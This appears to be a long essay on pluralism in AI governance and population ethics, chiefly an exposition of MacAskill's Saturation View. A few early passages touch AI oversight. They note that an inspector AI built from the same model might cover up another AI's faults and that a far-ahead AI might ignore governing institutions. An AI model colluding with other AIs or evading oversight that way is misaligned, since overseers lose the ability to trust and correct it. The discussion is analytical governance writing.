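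*Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance* describes a related prediction by Google DeepMind researchers, which they call "patchwork AGI". Companies may find it cheaper to combine many specialised agents than to use one general model, and the network might become generally intelligent even though no single agent is. Inspectors could record the messages between agents, which may be easier than interpreting one model's reasoning. But the network might become dangerous without anyone noticing.

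A large population of agents can contain few distinct minds. More than a million agents registered within days on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but the overwhelming majority were copies of the same Claude model.

Evans and colleagues also recommend building institutions for AI agents as carefully as the agents themselves. A court works because judges, lawyers and juries have defined roles, no matter who fills them. Governments would need AIs with explicit values, such as fairness and openness, to check the AIs of companies and of other branches of government. A labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring software for discrimination, while a court's AI might review the executive branch's risk assessments. Companies' AIs would check the government in return.

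This advice is good whether or not the prediction comes true, because governments already need to inspect software that people cannot check by hand. But the prediction is a poor reason to neglect other precautions. Evans and colleagues criticise policies that aim to prevent a single dominant AI, arguing that one may never exist. Even a small chance that they are wrong would justify some effort to prevent it, especially since an AI far ahead of all others might be able to ignore the institutions they propose.

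AIs can check one another only if they are both independent and different. An inspector is a weak check if the company it inspects can switch it off. An inspector built from the same model as the system it examines may miss the same faults or be more willing to cover them up. Courts also need a state that can enforce their judgments, and Evans and colleagues say little about who would enforce a ruling against the most powerful AI.

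### Experiments in living

People may disagree about how to live because nobody has yet tried most of the possibilities. Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian philosopher and statesman, argued in *The Limits of State Action*, written in the 1790s, that people need both freedom and a variety of situations in order to develop. John Stuart Mill took up the idea in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought society should permit different "experiments of living", as long as they did not harm others, because people can learn what a way of life is worth only by trying it. He credited Europe's progress to its "plurality of paths".

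A simple model shows how much people might learn by trying different ways of life. If an untried way of life is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100, one attempt will average 50. If people try nine and can then adopt the best, its value will average 90. With 99 attempts, the best will average 99.

Later attempts add much less than earlier ones, and once people have found the best life, they could all copy it. In this model, variety is useful only while there is more to learn. Mill answered that people differ, so no one life is best for everybody. Circumstances also change, and a society that had abandoned every alternative would have nothing to turn to.

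Experiments with new kinds of mind raise harder problems. A mind designed never to leave its community might also be designed to say it was happy, so its reports would be weak evidence of its happiness. And if the new minds enjoyed something that people could not experience, such as sharing every thought with a thousand others, people might learn little from their success about how to live.

Mill's argument does not strictly require many independent powers. A tolerant world government could protect experiments in living, as in Nozick's framework, although it might ban its critics' way of life as too dangerous. Having many independent powers would not guarantee such experiments either. Mill feared the pressure of custom as much as governments, and a hundred countries with the same customs would try few new ways of living.

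### A World of Views

*A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) was an early attempt to extend this kind of pluralism to posthuman minds. It describes an imagined society of augmented humans, intelligent machines, organisations and perhaps augmented apes and dolphins. Each has its own worldview, meaning its picture of the world and its values. Members can exchange or replace parts of their worldviews, and the worldviews stay open to contact with rival ones. In this society, temporary coalitions replace nation states.

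Veitas and Weinbaum begin their case for this world by arguing that the future is getting harder to predict. As societies become more connected and change faster, small accidents spread further and models based on the past become less reliable. The two therefore recommend experiment instead of control. They compare evolution to an investor who makes a huge number of small bets. Most species die out, with little harm to life as a whole, while a successful invention such as DNA copying spreads to almost every later form of life. The writer Nassim Taleb calls systems that benefit from shocks in this way "antifragile".

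The strategy works well when each failure is small. A hundred experiments that cost $1 each are worthwhile if one of them brings in $500. But if each also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying everything, the chance that one of the hundred does so is almost 10 per cent. Veitas and Weinbaum themselves point out that a person with modest means could develop a lethal biological agent, and that accidents spread quickly in a connected world. Both facts make failures more damaging. Evolution is also a cruel model, because its failed experiments were living things, many of which could suffer.

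They also assume that technology will bring enough abundance that nobody has to compete to survive. If so, worldviews in which growth matters little could last. But abundance does not end competition if some groups keep growing until resources are scarce again, as the busy lineage did in the argument for a singleton.

### Insurance against moral error

Moral hedging means dividing resources among several views of what is good, in case the one that seems best is wrong. If people filled the universe with copies of one supposedly ideal life but were wrong about what makes a life good, they might waste almost everything. With many kinds of life, at least some would probably be valuable.

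Suppose there are five theories of value, each with a 20 per cent chance of being true, and each recommends a different kind of life that is worth nothing if the theory is false. Devoting the whole future to one theory gives a one-in-five chance of a future worth 100. Dividing it equally among the five guarantees a future worth 20. Dividing it therefore makes the result more certain, but the average is 20 either way.

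Hedging does raise the average if the first resources spent on a good thing add the most value. Under the square-root rule that made a secure tenth better than a fight for everything, the equal division is worth about 45, while the single bet is still worth 20 on average. On the total view, each extra happy life adds as much value as the last, so this reason for hedging largely disappears.

Dividing resources among several kinds of life can also guarantee a partial disaster. If one of the five kinds involved terrible suffering that nobody had detected, putting everything into a single kind would have a four-in-five chance of avoiding it, while an equal division would certainly include it. A sensible hedge would leave out any kind of life that is terrible according to a credible theory, and would move resources away from any kind that evidence showed to be bad.

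That second precaution is easier under one power, because independent powers might refuse to give up their shares. But a single power will hedge only if it doubts its own values, while several powers with different values collectively hedge even if each is certain it is right.

### Which arguments need which kind of plurality

| Argument | Does it need many powers? | Does it need many kinds of mind? |
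|---|---|---|
| Preventing tyranny | Yes | No, since even clones can resist one another if their aims conflict |
| Containing a faulty AI | Yes | Yes, or all the AIs may share the fault |
| Using AIs to check other AIs | Yes | Yes, for the same reason |
| Solving difficult problems | No, since one owner can run a mixed team | Yes |
| Keeping unpopular research alive | Not strictly, but independent funding helps | Yes |
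| Experiments in living | No, if a single power protects them | Different lives are enough, but new kinds of mind allow more of them |
| Moral hedging | No, if a single power doubts its own values | Yes, if the theories of value call for different kinds |

If every power came to rely on the same AI model, having many powers would still clearly reduce only one danger in the table, tyranny. Even that protection could fail if a would-be tyrant found a flaw it could use to disable all its rivals' AIs at once.

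## Whether variety among minds is good in itself

Imagine a civilisation that has solved its problems, fears no tyrant and knows what makes a life good. It no longer needs different kinds of mind to catch one another's mistakes or to hedge against moral uncertainty. Suppose it made every later generation out of copies of its happiest member, so that everyone was slightly better off than before. Anyone who thinks this would still be a loss believes that variety has intrinsic value.

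### Variety and Homogeneity

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher Will MacAskill that grew out of joint work with Christian Tarsney, compares two imaginary worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives, and hardly any two are alike in body, personality, talents or achievements. The best lives are only modestly better than the worst. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety, with the same life history. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, although Homogeneity has more total welfare, a higher average and perfect equality.

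Most other theories of population ethics agree with the total view here, because they accept two principles:

- **Pareto:** if two worlds contain the same individuals, and one world is better for somebody and worse for nobody, that world is better.
- **Anonymity:** if two worlds have the same number of individuals at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Three people can stand for the vast number. In Variety, a painter has a welfare of 100, a mathematician 98 and a gardener 96. Homogeneity contains three identical painters at 100. In a third world, Variety*, the mathematician and the gardener keep their own kinds of life but have a welfare of 100, like the painter. By Pareto, Variety* is better than Variety. Variety* and Homogeneity have the same welfare levels, so by Anonymity they are equally good. Homogeneity must therefore be better than Variety.

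This proof works even if nobody can create Variety*, because Variety* is only a step in the comparison. But three people can each have a welfare level of 100 whether or not they are alike, so a theory based only on welfare levels cannot give variety any weight.

MacAskill solves this by applying both principles only when the kinds of life stay the same. Variety* is still better than Variety, but replacing the three different people in Variety* with three painters is no longer neutral. Only Anonymity has to be restricted in this example. Unrestricted Pareto fails in a different case, where the mathematician and the gardener gradually turn into copies of the painter while remaining the same people. Both would gain and nobody would lose, yet MacAskill could say that the world had become worse. He compares this to valuing nature for its own sake, which also implies that a change can benefit everyone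 slightly and still be bad overall.

In the past, nobody faced this choice between welfare and variety, because attempts to force people to be alike usually made them worse off. Digital minds could change that. A civilisation might search for the mind design that gets the most welfare from each unit of energy, then make as many exact copies as its energy allowed. If that design got 100 units of welfare from the energy that gave other good designs 90, a varied population would have about a tenth less welfare than the maximum possible. If a few designs tied for first place, a maximiser could mix them without losing welfare, but it would have no reason to.

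### A thousand people or a million Alices

In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) imagines that Alice, Bob and many others are 21 years old and dying of a disease that has spared their brains. Programmers have just enough time to scan them and continue their lives as software. They can either run N different people once each or run Alice's life N times. All the lives would be equally good. The programs affect nothing outside the computer and nobody watches them, so the only reason to run them is that the lives are worth living. Every copy of Alice receives the same random numbers, so they all think and feel exactly the same things until they die.

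Copying is cheaper, because programmers need to scan Alice only once. If a scan costs $1,000 and running a life costs $1, scanning and running a thousand different people costs $1,001,000. The same money would pay for a million copies of Alice. Someone who values each life equally, whether or not it is a copy, should therefore choose the million copies.

Kent describes two intuitions against valuing copies of a person as much as different people. "Replication inferiority" is the view that N copies of one person are worth less than N different people. "Replication futility" is the stronger view that the copies are worth no more than one such person, so that in a million copies, 999,999 would add nothing.

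Kent finds it hard to escape the thought that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people. The usual explanation for diminishing returns, that people enjoy an eleventh orange less than the first because they are tired of oranges, does not apply, since no Alice remembers being another Alice and nobody else meets any of them. Kent also says he would be glad of an extra year of life as an emulation, but a promise to replay the same year exactly on other computers would add little to his gratitude.

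He suggests that fairness may play a part, since it seems unjust to give Alice N lives and everyone else none. Fairness is a good reason to save Bob, but it has little to do with variety. If Bob and the others had brains exactly like Alice's, it would still be fairer to give each of them a life. In MacAskill's Homogeneity, people who never come into existence cannot complain of unfairness.

Kent also finds some support for futility in a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting the two halves of his brain into separate bodies, so that two people woke up with his memories and character. He noted that their two lives would together be twice as long as the rest of his own, yet he judged this division only about as good as ordinary survival. But Parfit was asking what the original person should hope for, and that person might not care about having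 a second successor, even though the second successor would care a great deal about their own life.

### One experience or two

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues for Duplication, the view that two brains in the same state have two separate experiences that feel exactly alike. Futility would be easy to explain under the alternative, Unification, on which the two brains share a single experience.

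His main argument is that if Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain to the world, and torturing someone would do no harm if an exact copy of the victim's brain state already existed somewhere. In an infinite universe, chance would probably produce every possible human brain state somewhere, so under Unification nobody could ever cause or prevent any experience.

Unification would also make it harder to learn from evidence. The radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a universe large enough to contain every possible observation, some observers will misread it as 3.1, but far more will read it correctly, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence. Under Unification, identical readings would count as one experience, so correct readings would no longer outnumber mistakes.

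Bostrom found only one explicit defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. In *One Self* (1990), Zuboff imagines that you and your duplicate lie unconscious side by side while someone exchanges your bodies bit by bit. No single exchange seems to move you to the other place, but by the end you seem to have switched. Zuboff concludes that you were in both places all along. Bostrom considers a version of the case with two brains and replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, whether we say the brains changed places or swapped their matter.

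Even with Duplication, it can be hard to count the copies. Kent points out that a computer running one Alice could equally be two computers running two Alices, if we imagine each of its wires as two thinner wires lying side by side. Bostrom answers that imagining this division changes nothing, but putting insulation between the halves does. Once insulated, the halves could carry out different computations, whereas before, current blocked in the upper half of a wire would flow through the lower half. Bostrom thinks the number of experiences might even be a fraction if the insulation leaks or the components are unreliable. A machine with 0.85 of a mind would feel nothing unusual, but there would be less of its experience, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do.

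Unification would be a poor basis for valuing variety even if it were true. In a follow-up post, also called *The Saturation View*, MacAskill points out that under unification an exact copy of a life adds nothing, while a copy that sees a slightly different background colour adds nearly as much as the original. Suppose the best possible life is worth 100 and very different lives are worth 99 each. A thousand exact copies of the best life would then be worth 100 in total, a thousand very different lives would be worth 99,000, and a thousand copies that differ only in background colour would be worth about 100,000. The ideal future would therefore consist of near copies of the best life rather than very different lives.

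Kent expects an AI told only that identical lives do not count separately to find the same loophole. He argues that small changes to a life should make only a small difference to its value. If an exact copy of Alice's life adds nothing, a copy in which one pixel of her vision is briefly the wrong shade cannot add a whole life's worth of value. The AI would therefore need a measure of how different two lives are, and a rule that a life very similar to an existing one adds little.

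If the range of possible lives is limited, a large enough population must contain near copies, though reaching that size might take a very long time. With 20 independent features and 100 noticeably different settings for each, there would be 10⁴⁰ kinds of life, a hundred times the number of simulated people that Bostrom thought our supercluster could support at once. But many of those kinds of life would not be good, and nobody knows how many features matter.

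Duplication does not imply that copies are as valuable as different people. Someone can accept that the second Alice has her own experiences and still think they add less value than a different person's would. But Bostrom's torture example makes it hard to claim that they add none. If torturing the second Alice is about as bad as torturing the first, it would be strange if making her happy did no good. MacAskill agrees that two blissful copies are much better than one. His Saturation View reduces the value of extra copies only gradually, so it is a form of replication inferiority rather than replication futility.

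### Arguments for intrinsic value

MacAskill first asks readers to imagine a moment of love, insight or spiritual experience far more wonderful than any that anyone has known. A civilisation could use the same resources to create a slightly better moment, so it repeats the better one almost endlessly and the first never happens. He feels this as a tremendous loss.

A reader in a LessWrong discussion of *The Saturation View* was not persuaded, and suggested that the sense of loss might come from the fact that new experiences are usually useful. The reader added that a person with no memory of either moment would choose the better one every time. This is a good account of what the person should choose for their own sake, but it doesn't settle which world is better. The example is most convincing when very little welfare is lost. Many people would replace one of a trillion repetitions with the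 only instance of the other moment, which would reduce total welfare by almost nothing. They might still refuse to give up a tenth of all welfare for a fully varied world.

His next argument starts from choices within one life. Most people offered an extremely long life would prefer many different wonderful experiences to a single perfect moment repeated for ever, even if they were guaranteed never to be bored. Several philosophers, including C. I. Lewis, R. M. Hare and MacAskill, have proposed judging an outcome by imagining that you had to live every life in it. If you would rather live a billion different lives than the same life a billion times, you have a reason to prefer Variety.

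However, you would have to forget each life before starting the next, or the later ones would not be exact copies. You would therefore never notice the repetition, and whether unnoticed repetition matters is the question the argument was supposed to settle. Another contributor to the LessWrong discussion objected that people judge a life as a whole and do not simply fill it with as many good things as possible, whereas someone comparing worlds has less reason to judge them as wholes. People also value some kinds of sameness in their own lives. Many would rather have one fifty-year marriage than five ten-year ones, and if such preferences carried over to whole populations, they would sometimes favour uniformity.

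MacAskill also argues from the value of doing something for the first time. Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than any replica of it, and the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth. The first life or experience of its kind might likewise have special value. He suggests that even someone who cares only about welfare can partly accept this, because the original *David* made a new kind of experience possible.

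The comparison with art is weaker than it looks, because a statue does not benefit from existing. A replica of *David* is valuable mainly to the people who see it, and they may already have seen another, but a copy of Alice has a life that is valuable to her, and she is no less happy because someone else has had the same happiness before. Similarly, the thousandth explorer to make a journey may achieve something less impressive than the first did, but can enjoy it just as much.

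Finally, MacAskill cites the principle of plenitude, which he traces through Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz, and which holds that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would create many kinds of worthwhile being, not only the best kind. Thomas Aquinas held that a universe of angels and other things is better than one of angels alone, even though an angel is better than a stone. The tradition shows that the preference for variety is old and widespread. But an all-powerful creator can add a new kind without giving up anything better, whereas a civilisation with limited energy has to create fewer of the best lives to make room for others. So a person could agree that God should add the gardener to a world of painters without accepting that people should replace a painter with a gardener.

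MacAskill also considers variety among lives of suffering. In his Diverse Hell, every victim endures a different torture. Uniform Hell contains the same number of victims, but all are exact copies of the worst-off victim in Diverse Hell, so it has slightly more suffering. In his draft, MacAskill leans towards thinking Diverse Hell is still worse, though he finds this less clear than the case of good lives. Anyone who cares about variety only among good lives has to explain why it matters there but not among bad ones.

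### A useful preference taken too far

Critics can explain the preference for Variety without giving variety any intrinsic value. Differences among people have been useful throughout human history, because people who differ can teach one another, trade and survive different diseases. Uncertainty about what makes a life good is also a reason not to stake everything on one kind of life. People used to these benefits may still prefer variety when asked to imagine that the benefits are gone, just as many people refuse juice that has touched a sterilised cockroach even though they know it is safe.

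MacAskill accepts that variety is often useful and that hedging is sometimes wise, but Homogeneity still seems worse to him even allowing for both. This is a reasonable report of his judgement, though it can't show where the judgement came from. The critics' explanation doesn't refute his view either, since pain also helps people to survive and is still bad in itself.

Some readers do not share this intuition. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, the philosopher Elliott Thornley wrote that Homogeneity seemed obviously better to him.

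### Better for no one

Thornley argues that turning Homogeneity into Variety would mean making some particular person's life worse without making anyone else's better. You could tell that person that the universe had become more varied, but nobody in it would benefit. He quotes Bostrom's view in *Deep Utopia* that the important question about a utopia is "How good is it to live in?", not how interesting it is to look at.

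The objection is strongest if the same people would exist in both worlds. If the gardener and the third copy of the painter are different people, choosing Variety makes neither of them worse off, because each would exist in only one world. This is the non-identity problem again, but Thornley could drop the claim about harm and still say that Variety is better for no one.

*The Reified Referent*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, develops this point with two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, the first has a foot massage and the second has a wonderful meal. In the other, both have the meal. The massage and the meal are equally good, so neither person has any reason to prefer one world. Any pleasure people take in novelty is already part of their welfare. According to the post, anyone who prefers the more varied world is imagining an observer who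 looks into both rooms and gets bored by the repetition.

One of MacAskill's two answers to Thornley is that claims about the value of variety concern the pattern of welfare in the world, not how well off each person is. If Pareto rules out such claims, it also rules out any intrinsic value in nature, art or knowledge that could ever outweigh a small benefit to people. The objection therefore commits its supporters to a lot, but some of them accept the consequence. *The Reified Referent* denies that truth and biodiversity have intrinsic value.

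His other answer is that a person who chooses a varied life also makes some moments worse. On a day when you could have relived your best experience, you have a slightly worse one instead, and that day's version of you gains nothing from the variety. Most people do not think this is a good objection to a varied life. If the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance, as many utilitarians believe, then a less happy person in Variety has no better objection.

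But the moments of one life belong to someone who can remember some of them, look forward to others and want the whole to be varied. Nobody has that relation to both lives of the two people in sealed rooms. MacAskill also recognises that doubts about the boundaries between people might lead us to treat everyone as part of one great life, in which repetition matters, or to treat every moment as separate, which most naturally leads to the total view.

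*The Reified Referent* admits that a similar problem is puzzling. Nobody feels the sum of everyone's welfare, yet the total view ranks worlds by it. And if the people in the two rooms have welfare of 2 and 10, neither feels the inequality, but many of us would rather both had 6. The paper replies that a sum at least counts things that somebody feels.

Equality also differs from variety. Moving two people from 2 and 10 to 6 and 6 helps the worse-off person, so we might do it for that person's sake. Lowering the better-off person from 10 to 2 would also produce equality, but it would help nobody, and most people see little good in it. Replacing the second meal with a slightly less enjoyable massage is more like this second change.

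### Copied communities

Another reply is that variety may be better for the people who live in it, in which case ordinary concern for welfare already favours it. A reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that if everyone were a copy of the best-off person, the friends and lovers whom that person remembers would not exist, and the relationships would be illusions. If real relationships are part of a good life, the copies would be much worse off than they believed. If they knew the truth, they would live in a dull society where they never met anyone different.

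A civilisation could solve this problem by copying whole communities. A commenter on MacAskill's follow-up post argued that if relationships between different people are part of welfare, the best thing to copy might be something like an improved Earth. The commenter also argued that a universe full of identical Earths is not obviously worse than a more varied one. Each Earth would have its own painters, gardeners, friendships and arguments, and nobody on it would have to be lonely or deceived.

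In Kent's thought experiment, programmers who worry that Alice would be lonely can emulate her community and either copy it or create different communities. Much of the dislike of Homogeneity may come from imagining lonely or narrow lives, and copying whole Earths would remove that reason. Some people will still feel that a billion Earths with the same history and symphonies leave out too much, whatever relationships their inhabitants have.

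### What the two sides cannot prove

Even after assuming away usefulness, uncertainty, loneliness and deception, the two sides disagree about whether one world can be better than another without being better for anyone. Thornley's side thinks that value must be value for someone. MacAskill's side thinks that a world can also be better because of what it contains as a whole. Neither side can prove its starting point to the other, but each can show that the other's has unwelcome consequences.

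People who value variety have to accept that the value of a new life depends partly on other lives, including those of ancient Egyptians or distant aliens whom the new person will never affect. Critics find this absurd, but MacAskill thinks it is sometimes natural. If trillions of perfect replicas of Egyptian society had already existed, he would see more value in creating something new.

Valuing copies less could also have bad results for people who already exist. One reader with an identical twin asked whether this made him worth less than other people. Kent warns that such ideas could become an excuse to dehumanise unpopular groups, and suggests treating any two humans alive today as completely different for this purpose. That protects the twin, but not digital people. If rescuers could save either eleven identical emulations or ten different ones, a strong preference for variety would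 favour the ten, though each of the eleven has just as much to lose. A defender of variety could avoid this by giving everyone who already exists an equal claim to rescue, and counting variety only when deciding whom to create.

Even someone who accepts that variety has intrinsic value might give it very little weight. In the example of the painter, the mathematician and the gardener, choosing Variety over Homogeneity means giving up 6 of 300 units of welfare. A person might gladly give up that 2 per cent but refuse to give up half.

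## A formal theory of the value of variety: the Saturation View

Anyone who values variety has to decide how much welfare to give up for it. The Saturation View, which MacAskill set out in the draft that Forethought published in April 2026, measures variety and welfare on one scale. Its central claim is that once a world contains many near copies of an experience, each further copy adds less value than the one before. MacAskill and Tarsney plan to turn the draft into a joint academic paper, and MacAskill expects it to change in several ways.

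MacAskill also hopes the theory will be the "Theory X" that Parfit looked for but did not find in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), one that could rank populations of different sizes without absurd results. MacAskill thinks philosophers have missed a plausible candidate because they paid too little attention to variety.

### How the theory works

MacAskill compares the range of possible experiences to a colour wheel under many tiny lamps. Each point on the wheel is a type of experience, and similar types lie close together. A good experience sends current to the lamp at its own point and to lamps nearby, and better experiences send more. Each addition of current brightens a region less than the last, and the brightness can never pass a fixed limit. Bad experiences light a second wheel in the same way. The value of the world is the total brightness of the first wheel minus that of the second.

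An experience's type includes whatever makes it different in kind from other experiences, such as what it is about, whether it is visual or auditory, and whether it feels like awe or cosiness. Type does not include how good the experience is, so improving an experience does not by itself change its type.

In symbols, the value of a world w is

V(w) = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s),

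where the integrals run over all types s, and

I⁺(s) = Σ f(uᵢ) × κ(d(tᵢ, s) / R(uᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all experiences with positive welfare. I⁻(s) is the same sum over experiences with negative welfare, with −uᵢ in place of uᵢ.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| w | A world, which is a list of experiences |
| tᵢ, uᵢ | The type and the welfare of experience number i |
| s | Any point on the map of possible types |
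| d(tᵢ, s) | The distance between two types, which is small if they are similar |
| μ | The measure that gives the size of each region of the map |
| f | The rule that turns welfare into intensity, normally f(u) = u |
| R(u) | The reach of an experience, which may grow with its welfare but only up to a limit |
| κ | The fall-off, which is 1 at the experience's own type and 0 at the edge of its reach |
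| I⁺(s), I⁻(s) | The intensity of good and of bad experience at s |
| φ | The saturation function, which turns intensity into brightness and rises ever more slowly from 0 towards 1 |
| C(s) | The cap, or the most value available at s, which adds up to a finite amount over the whole map |

MacAskill illustrates the theory with a three-by-three grid. The centre cell represents barely good or barely bad experiences, with welfare between −0.01 and 0.01. The eight cells around it represent clearly good or bad types of experience. Each of these experiences divides its welfare equally among its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally, so a corner type reaches four cells and a side type reaches six. Experiences in the centre affect only the centre. Every cell has a cap of 1, and its brightness at intensity x is φ(x) = x/(x + 1), so an intensity of 1 gives a brightness of 0.5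 and an intensity of 3 gives 0.75.

Suppose one corner type has a total welfare of 8, the side type next to it has 6, and another corner type has −4. The 8 units add an intensity of 2 to each of four cells. The 6 units add 1 to each of six cells, including those four. Four cells now have an intensity of 3 and two have 1, so their total brightness is 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. The suffering gives four cells a negative intensity of 1 each, for a total negative brightness of 2, so the world is worth 4 − 2 = 2.

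Now put 600 units of welfare into a single side type. Six cells have an intensity of 100 each, and the world is worth 6 × 100/101, or about 5.94. If the eight outer types share the 600 units equally, the centre has an intensity of 125, each side cell 75 and each corner cell 43.75. The world is then worth

125/126 + 4 × 75/76 + 4 × 43.75/44.75 ≈ 8.85.

| Total welfare | All in one side type | Spread over eight types |
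|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
| 600 | 5.94 | 8.85 |
| Without limit | approaches 6 | approaches 9 |

Variety makes almost no difference when there is little welfare, and the theory then nearly agrees with the total view, but variety makes an enormous difference at large scales. Twenty units of welfare spread over the eight types are worth 6.04, more than any amount of welfare in one type. Someone who would give up 2 per cent of all welfare for variety, but not half, will find this hard to accept.

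MacAskill thinks the real map would need at least trillions of trillions of cells, with each experience reaching only a minute part of it. An unlimited number of copies of one experience could then achieve only a minute fraction of the possible value, a smaller fraction than in the grid. He also expects regions to fill up far more slowly than in the grid, so the theory would differ from the total view only when there were vast numbers of near copies.

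### The Repugnant Conclusion

On the total view, any population of excellent lives is worse than some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and pictured the barely worthwhile lives as containing nothing but potatoes and Muzak. For example, a hundred billion people with a welfare of 0.003 each have a total of 300 million units, which is more than the 100 million units of a million people with a welfare of 100 each.

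Rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid this conclusion, because the Mere Addition Paradox reaches it in two steps that each seem innocent. The million people start at 100. In the first step, each of them rises to 101, and a hundred billion people are added at 0.001. Everyone who already existed is better off, and the new lives are worth living, so the world seems at least as good as before. Total welfare is now 201 million, or about 0.002 per person. In the second step, everyone moves to 0.003. Average welfare rises and inequality disappears, so this seems better still, but now everyone's life is barely worth living.

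MacAskill accepts both steps only when they leave people's types unchanged, just as he restricts the Pareto and Anonymity principles that favour Homogeneity over Variety. If each life is a single experience and the original million are spread over the eight outer types, their world is worth almost 9. The hundred billion extra people go into the centre cell. Bringing everyone to 0.003 would mean moving the million to the centre too, because the outer types contain no experiences that faint. The second step therefore changes people's types and destroys most of the variety, leaving a world worth less than 1, so MacAskill can reject it.

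The paradox is blocked by an assumption called low-welfare confinement: no collection of barely good experiences, however large and well arranged, can be as valuable as the best collection of better ones. If barely good experiences could belong to any of the eight outer types and reach the neighbouring cells, 600,000 of them with a welfare of 0.001 each would be worth 8.85, more than the 7.99 for eight experiences with a welfare of 10, one of each type. With enough barely good experiences, the Repugnant Conclusion would return.

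MacAskill defends the assumption by arguing that the map only has to capture the variety worth having, not any independent facts about similarity. He takes people's dislike of the Repugnant Conclusion as evidence that barely good lives contain little of that variety. He also argues that some experiences, such as a creative insight, can't be barely pleasant the way a bike ride can.

A reader of Forethought's post on the Effective Altruism Forum called the assumption an ad hoc patch, and thought barely good lives might be more varied than excellent ones. The objection is fair against MacAskill's first defence. If the map is based partly on our dislike of the Repugnant Conclusion, the theory shows that we can consistently dislike that conclusion and value variety, but it gives no further reason to think the conclusion false. The argument about creative insight is better because it doesn't rely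 on that dislike, but nobody has compared the variety of faint and intense experiences.

Even that argument does not apply to whole lives. A "rollercoaster" life could contain every kind of joy and enough agony to leave it barely worth living. MacAskill therefore prefers to apply the theory to experiences. This allows a version of the Repugnant Conclusion in which a vast population of rollercoaster lives is better than a smaller population of excellent ones. He does not find that version repugnant, and he is commissioning research on whether other people do.

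He also chooses experiences as the units because, if whole lives were used instead, helping someone with a very unusual life could be better than giving more help to someone worse off whose life resembled many others. But this choice weakens the theory's support for a population of different people. Suppose one long life contained all eight types of experience in equal amounts. Copies of that life with a total welfare of 600 would be worth 8.85, the same as a population of specialists with the same experiences. On a map with trillions of trillions of types, an ordinary life could contain only a tiny part of the whole, so different lives would still be needed to cover it, though they would matter only because of the experiences they contained.

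### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

The total view also implies that any guaranteed good outcome is worse than a tiny chance of a sufficiently better one. Philosophers call this fanaticism. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of 10¹⁹ happy lives, and otherwise none, has ten times the expected value of a trillion equally happy lives for certain.

In the nine-cell model, a gamble that yields an outcome with probability p, and nothing otherwise, is worth less than 9p, however good the outcome. The varied world with 600 units of welfare is worth 8.85, so it is better than any such gamble with less than a 98.3 per cent chance of success. In general, a guaranteed outcome B is better than any such gamble whenever p is below V(B)/V_max, where V_max is the upper limit on value.

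The most persuasive argument for fanaticism proceeds by small steps. Suppose you can trade a guaranteed good future for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten times as much welfare. The trade seems worth making, and so does repeating it. On the total view, every trade is worth making, since each makes the expected value almost ten times larger. But after 50,000 trades, the chance of getting anything is about 2 in 10²².

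The Saturation View gives a reason to stop after two trades. Starting from 600 units spread over eight types, the first trade raises the expected value from 8.850 to 8.976, and the second raises it to 8.980. The third would lower it to 8.973, because value is already close to its maximum and more welfare can add very little.

Diminishing returns alone would not give this result. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why φ should have a ceiling, since a logarithm also has diminishing returns. With a logarithm, variety would still have value, but enough copies could outweigh anything, and both fanaticism and the Repugnant Conclusion would return. MacAskill includes the ceiling because no number of copies of one good experience seems better than a highly varied, excellent world. People who share that judgment need a ceiling, but someone can think variety has some value without needing one.

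The cap over the whole map also has to be finite. If there were infinitely many types, all equally valuable, total value would again have no upper limit.

### Dependence on distant lives

A ranking of worlds is separable if people who are the same in every option make no difference to which option is better. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) explain why a closely related property, additivity, matters in practice. If the value of a world is a sum over individuals, the number of people who might live in the future can make preventing extinction overwhelmingly important. This need not follow if value is not additive. On the Saturation View, a future a thousand times larger is hardly better than a smaller one that already covers most of the map. Extinction today could still be a terrible loss, because humanity has covered very little of the map.

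Separability fails in the nine-cell model. If nobody else exists, 8 units of welfare in one corner type are worth 2.67 and 4 units in the opposite corner type are worth 2, so the 8 units are better. But if a distant galaxy already contains 400 units of the first type, adding 8 more increases the value of the world by less than 0.001, while adding 4 units of the other type increases it by 1.5. People here should then choose the 4 units, even though their choice doesn't affect anyone in the distant galaxy.

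MacAskill accepts that this follows from valuing variety, but he thinks it would rarely matter. If each experience reaches only a tiny part of the map, two small populations will seldom overlap, and their values add up when they don't. The saturation function could also stay almost linear until a region was nearly full. With φ(x) = x/(1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10), an intensity of 0.5 gives a brightness within one part in 10,000 of 0.5, whereas x/(x + 1) gives 0.33. He compares the total view to Newton's physics, which works well in ordinary conditions and fails in extreme ones.

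The reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the reply does not help with very large populations. The Repugnant Conclusion also depends on enormous populations, so defenders of a theory designed to avoid it cannot dismiss objections that involve such populations. People also cannot find out what experiences exist in galaxies too distant to observe.

Another critic argued that if nobody had ever eaten an M&M and perfect bliss was already common, giving one person an M&M could be better than giving bliss to any number of miserable people. The arithmetic supports this claim. Raising the intensity in a cell from one billion to two billion adds half a billionth to its brightness, while a pleasure with a welfare of 0.001 in a dark cell adds about 0.001, two million times as much.

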